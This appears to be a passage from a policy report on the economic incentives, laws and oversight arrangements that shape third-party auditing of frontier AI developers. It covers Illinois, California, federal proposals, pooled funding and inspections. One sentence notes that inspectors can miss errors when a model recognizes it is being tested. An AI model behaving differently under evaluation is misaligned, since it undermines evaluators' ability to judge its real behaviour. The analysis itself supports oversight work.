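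Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risk and following it. The auditor doesn't have to test a model. The developer's plan must explain how it uses outside evaluators, so the law may create some work for organizations like METR. But checking a company's internal controls against accepted auditing standards is closer to what accounting firms do.

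A legal requirement for audits makes demand for them more secure. Suppose eight developers each pay $10 million a year for an audit, and auditors keep 10 percent of that as profit. At a 10 percent discount rate, the business is worth $27 million if there is a 20 percent yearly risk that it ends, and $53 million if the law cuts that risk to 5 percent. But the developer chooses the auditor and can replace it the next year, so keeping each client also becomes more valuable, and G rises along with V.

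The number of clients per auditor matters more. If four auditors split the eight developers equally, each would have two clients. With a 10 percent chance of losing a client over an unwelcome finding, p × L would have to be at least 5 percent, which is above the middle estimate of 2 percent for METR and Irregular. A single auditor with all eight clients would need only 1.25 percent, but developers would then have nobody else to hire.

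The Act forbids fees that depend on the result, and it bars anyone from auditing a company if either has a financial interest in the other. It doesn't define "financial interest", so it's unclear whether Accenture, which uses Claude and helps sell it, could audit Anthropic.

Another clause requires a developer to publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, so the developer can't collect three reports and release only the best. But a developer that expects an unfavorable report could still end the contract before the auditor delivers it.

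The law should raise p a little. The lead auditor must sign the results, the report must list everyone who worked on it, and the developer must keep an unredacted copy until five years after it withdraws the model, so an investigator could compare an old finding with later events. The public will learn less, because although developers must report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours, those reports are exempt from public records requests and the state will publish only anonymized totals. An incident could therefore contradict an auditor's conclusion without outsiders connecting the two.

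The Act fines only developers, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It doesn't license auditors, inspect their work or give the state a way to disqualify a bad one. It leaves other laws in place, so people might still be able to sue an auditor for fraud or negligence.

### California's revocable designation

Under California's SB 813, which the governor signed in September 2026, a state agency will designate qualified AI auditors as independent verification organizations (IVOs), a status they could later lose. The agency has until January 2028 to write the criteria for designation and the procedures for suspending or ending it.

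According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider these grounds for taking a designation away:

- failure to follow appropriate standards
- material misrepresentations in an application, audit report or required disclosure
- conflicts of interest that impair independence
- inadequate documentation
- lapses in cybersecurity
- conduct that reasonably casts doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence

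The list covers carelessness but not simply being wrong, so an IVO that made an honest mistake and kept good records would have a defense. Irregular's customers forgave it for leaving its test machines online, but a licensing agency could treat a similar lapse as grounds for suspension.

The size of the threat depends on how much of an evaluator's work requires the designation. In METR's middle case, L was 20 percent, and the expected loss of $280,000 was smaller than the $350,000 temptation. Suppose a discredited finding also brings a 50 percent chance of losing the designation. If all of the evaluator's work required the designation, L would rise to 60 percent and the expected loss to $840,000, well above the temptation. If only 5 percent of its work did, L would be 22 percent and the expected loss $308,000, still less than the temptation.

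For now California is much closer to the second case, because SB 813 doesn't require anyone to hire an IVO. It does give developers a reason to get audited. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. But this clause concerns only the standard, so a developer might get the same benefit from an auditor that had lost its designation.

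Like Illinois, California lets developers choose their evaluators and pay them at market rates that don't depend on the result. The agency must also consider whether an IVO is free of "operational or management dependence" on the company it assesses. A strict reading could exclude embedded evaluators, who rely on the developer for equipment and access. The law sets no fines for IVOs and doesn't protect them from lawsuits.

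Kalkar and colleagues report that Connecticut has created a pilot program with up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs). An Ohio bill would let the state revoke an evaluator's license if its methods became obsolete, a failure that customers might be slow to notice.

### Proposals in Congress

A federal law could combine Illinois's required audits with California's revocable status. Under the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, IVOs licensed by CAISI would audit frontier developers twice a year. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act as a stand-alone bill drawn from that draft. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the bill on July 23, and its duties vary by the size of the developer, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced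 AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026). Under the bill, the Commerce Department would license the IVOs, and the largest developers would need an assessment every six months.

If developers could use only licensed evaluators, an evaluator that lost its license would lose all its required audits. V would also rise, because two assessments a year bring in more revenue than one.

The June draft would also weaken the bond by protecting IVOs from lawsuits except for willful misconduct. A careless evaluator could then lose its reputation and perhaps its license, but it wouldn't have to compensate anyone. Brundage and colleagues make a good case for some protection, since evaluators are small compared with the companies they assess and might refuse the riskiest models for fear of a huge lawsuit. They recommend protecting only evaluators that follow established good practice, and keeping either the developer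 or the evaluator liable for harm.

Liability can't fully ensure that an evaluator takes care, because the evaluator can pay damages only up to what it has. Insurance could pay more, and the insurer would then have its own reason to check the evaluator's work.

Neither federal proposal is law. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act. But as of mid-September, none of the bills in Saxena's (2026) *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* had reached the House floor, and in October Kalkar and colleagues still listed the FRONTIER Act as introduced. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

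A federal law might also replace the state ones. The June draft would override some of them, and Illinois will let developers comply with its Act by following federal rules that it considers at least as strict.

### Rules on conflicts of interest

Evaluators can adopt some rules without waiting for a law. The AI Evaluator Forum produced AEF-1, which Brundage and colleagues describe as the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation. By their account, it forbids payment that depends on the result, requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and lets them choose their own methods. It also covers disclosure of who did the evaluation, what access they had and what they couldn't publish.

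Brundage and colleagues go further, saying that a lead auditor should own no shares in the company under review and that everyone else on the team should disclose theirs. They also say auditors should keep audits separate from consulting, and people who move between developers and auditors should wait before auditing their former employer. Because experts are scarce, recent employees of a developer could still do narrow technical tasks as subcontractors.

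Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to avoid depending heavily on one client. Other industries often set the limit at 10 or 15 percent of a firm's yearly fees. A 15 percent limit would be enough in the middle case, since a 10 percent chance of losing a client worth 15 percent of V makes the temptation 1.5 percent of V, below the expected loss of 2 percent. But a firm that only evaluated frontier models would need at least seven clients to stay within the limit, and they concede that the threshold may have to be higher for AI.

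They doubt that such rules are enough while developers choose their own auditors, so they called for progress by the end of 2026 toward other ways of paying for audits. Illinois and California both passed their laws that year, and under both the developer still pays.

### How a pooled fund would work

In a pooled fund, developers still pay for evaluations but don't choose who does them. Kalkar and colleagues give the most detailed plan:

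1. A law requires developers to pay a fee in advance. The fee depends on how much work their models are likely to need.
2. A fund administrator collects the money. It sits inside the body that designates IVOs but has separate management, and neither developers nor evaluators help to govern it.
3. IVOs bid for each evaluation by submitting a plan. A committee rejects inadequate plans and compares costs only among the rest.
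4. The committee assigns the work. The developer can object to an evaluator that has a documented conflict or lacks a qualification, but can't name the one it wants.
5. The administrator pays as the IVO completes agreed stages, whatever it finds.
6. The committee considers reviews of the IVO's past work when it makes later assignments, so the developer doesn't control renewal.

Parts of this system already exist in other industries. American public companies must pay fees to support the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees their auditors. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that fund the government's review of their products.

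*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a fund that could start without a law. Developers would contribute about 0.05 percent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million each for the largest companies. The fund, run by an independent nonprofit, would choose and pay the evaluators. An evaluator working with a single developer would have to move to another after a set period. Five developers paying the minimum would provide $50 million a year, about twice the budget that METR's new commitments could support.

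A voluntary fund leaves developers some leverage because they can stop contributing. Meta put $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on Meta's platforms. The trust protects board members' contracts from Meta, but the board still relies on Meta to add money. In a voluntary AI fund, no single developer could punish an evaluator, but developers together could shrink the fund if they found its evaluators too troublesome.

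### Why past quality has to count

A pooled fund should greatly reduce G, because an angry developer can't take away the evaluator's next contract. It could reduce L by even more than G, because a discredited evaluator keeps getting work if the administrator simply gives each qualified evaluator a turn.

The table compares three arrangements for an evaluator with four equal sources of work. The assumptions are that p is 10 percent and that pooling fees cuts the chance of losing work over an unwelcome finding from 10 percent to 1 percent.

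| Arrangement | L | Expected loss, p × L × V | Temptation, G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers choose and pay | 20% | 2% of V | 2.5% of V |
| Pooled fund, everyone takes a turn | 1% | 0.1% of V | 0.25% of V |
| Pooled fund, assignments reward past quality | 50% | 5% of V | 0.25% of V |

Rotating assignments among evaluators removes 90 percent of the temptation but 95 percent of the expected loss, so an evaluator still has a small financial reason to shade its findings. When assignments reward quality, the expected loss is 20 times the temptation. The percentages are guesses, but the comparison shows why the last step in Kalkar and colleagues' plan matters.

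The administrator must also be able to recognize good evaluations. If it relied on the number of problems an evaluator reported, evaluators would exaggerate, and relying on developers' complaints would give developers back the influence the fund was meant to remove.

A pooled fund can also pay for more careful evaluation, because an administrator acting for the public can include extra testing in the contract. The administrator would then need to check that the evaluator had done it properly.

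Licensing, required audits and pooled fees would not give evaluators the access they need. A developer that can't choose its evaluator might still withhold records or delay its answers. Kalkar and colleagues propose letting a neutral arbitrator settle disputes over access with binding decisions.

### Inspecting the evaluators

Inspections could expose some wrong findings before an accident does. Kalkar and colleagues want the designating body to review a random sample of evaluations, the most consequential ones, and any that attract credible complaints. An IVO whose conclusion was unsupported would have to redo the analysis at its own expense. After serious or repeated failures, it would get no new assignments and could lose its designation.

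Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modeled on the PCAOB, that could revoke credentials and impose fines. Its methods would include having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access.

Suppose inspectors repeat one in five evaluations and catch 60 percent of the shaded findings among them. That adds a 12 percent chance of exposure. If p was 10 percent before, it rises to 21 percent. If it was 1 percent, as it might be for a claim about a rare catastrophe that rests on secret evidence, it rises to 13 percent. Inspections therefore help most where the ordinary risk to reputation deters shading least, if inspectors can see the unredacted evidence.

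An evaluator can lose its next assignment because of a confidential inspection if the fund administrator sees the result. Publishing the result would also damage the evaluator's reputation.

Inspectors will miss errors they share with the evaluator, for example if the model recognizes that both are testing it. Inspections should be better at catching softened conclusions, missing records and work the evaluator never did.

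Repeating a full evaluation might cost as much as the first one did. Kalkar and colleagues propose setting aside part of the pooled fund for repeat tests, which neither the developers nor the original evaluator could veto. Because there are so few large developers, inspectors could probably afford to repeat a larger share of the work than regulators can in financial auditing.

### Capture, scarcity and large firms

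A licensing body that can punish dishonest evaluators can also punish honest ones. If CAISI or the Commerce Department issued the licenses, an administration that disliked a finding could threaten the evaluator's whole business. A pooled fund has a similar weakness because it replaces several customers with one. An evaluator that no longer fears any single developer may start writing what it thinks the fund's administrator wants to read.

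Developers could gain influence over the licensing body too. California's law requires the agency to consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. The agency needs the engineers' technical knowledge, but they will help write the criteria for the people who check their employers.

Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the designating body could be outside government, like the nonprofit that accredits American engineering degrees. Brundage and colleagues would give their oversight body several sources of funding and many board members from outside AI and auditing. More than one government could appoint and remove members. This would make the body harder for one administration to control, but the governments might take a long time to agree on revoking anyone's license.

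Qualified evaluators are scarce. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialized nonprofits and government institutes employed only a few hundred people full-time on frontier AI safety evaluation. If the law requires more audits than these people can do well, auditors will skip steps. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows for the shortage by requiring outside evaluation only if a developer can find a qualified evaluator, but this gives developers who can't find one an excuse to go without.

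Scarcity also makes the threat of revocation less believable. A regulator might hesitate to close one of four qualified evaluators if developers would then have to wait months for a required audit. In the earlier example, lowering the chance of losing the designation from 50 percent to 10 percent would reduce L from 60 percent to 28 percent and the expected loss from $840,000 to about $390,000. Training more evaluators would therefore make the existing ones easier to discipline. Brundage and colleagues suggest recruiting academic researchers, many of whom already have the technical skills.

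Large firms have an advantage under many of these rules because they can afford compliance departments and easily keep each AI developer below 15 percent of their fees. A specialist with three developers as clients can't stay below that limit, even if it does better work. But a strict ban on selling other services to the company under evaluation, which Kalkar and colleagues would apply to IVOs, would hurt large consulting firms more than specialists. It could force a firm like Accenture to choose between evaluating a developer and selling it other services.

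Specialists could bring their skills to required audits as subcontractors, with a larger firm responsible for the whole audit. But if only the larger firm's name appeared on the report, the specialists would have little reputation at stake. Illinois's list of the people who worked on an audit partly solves this, as long as the developer doesn't redact the names.
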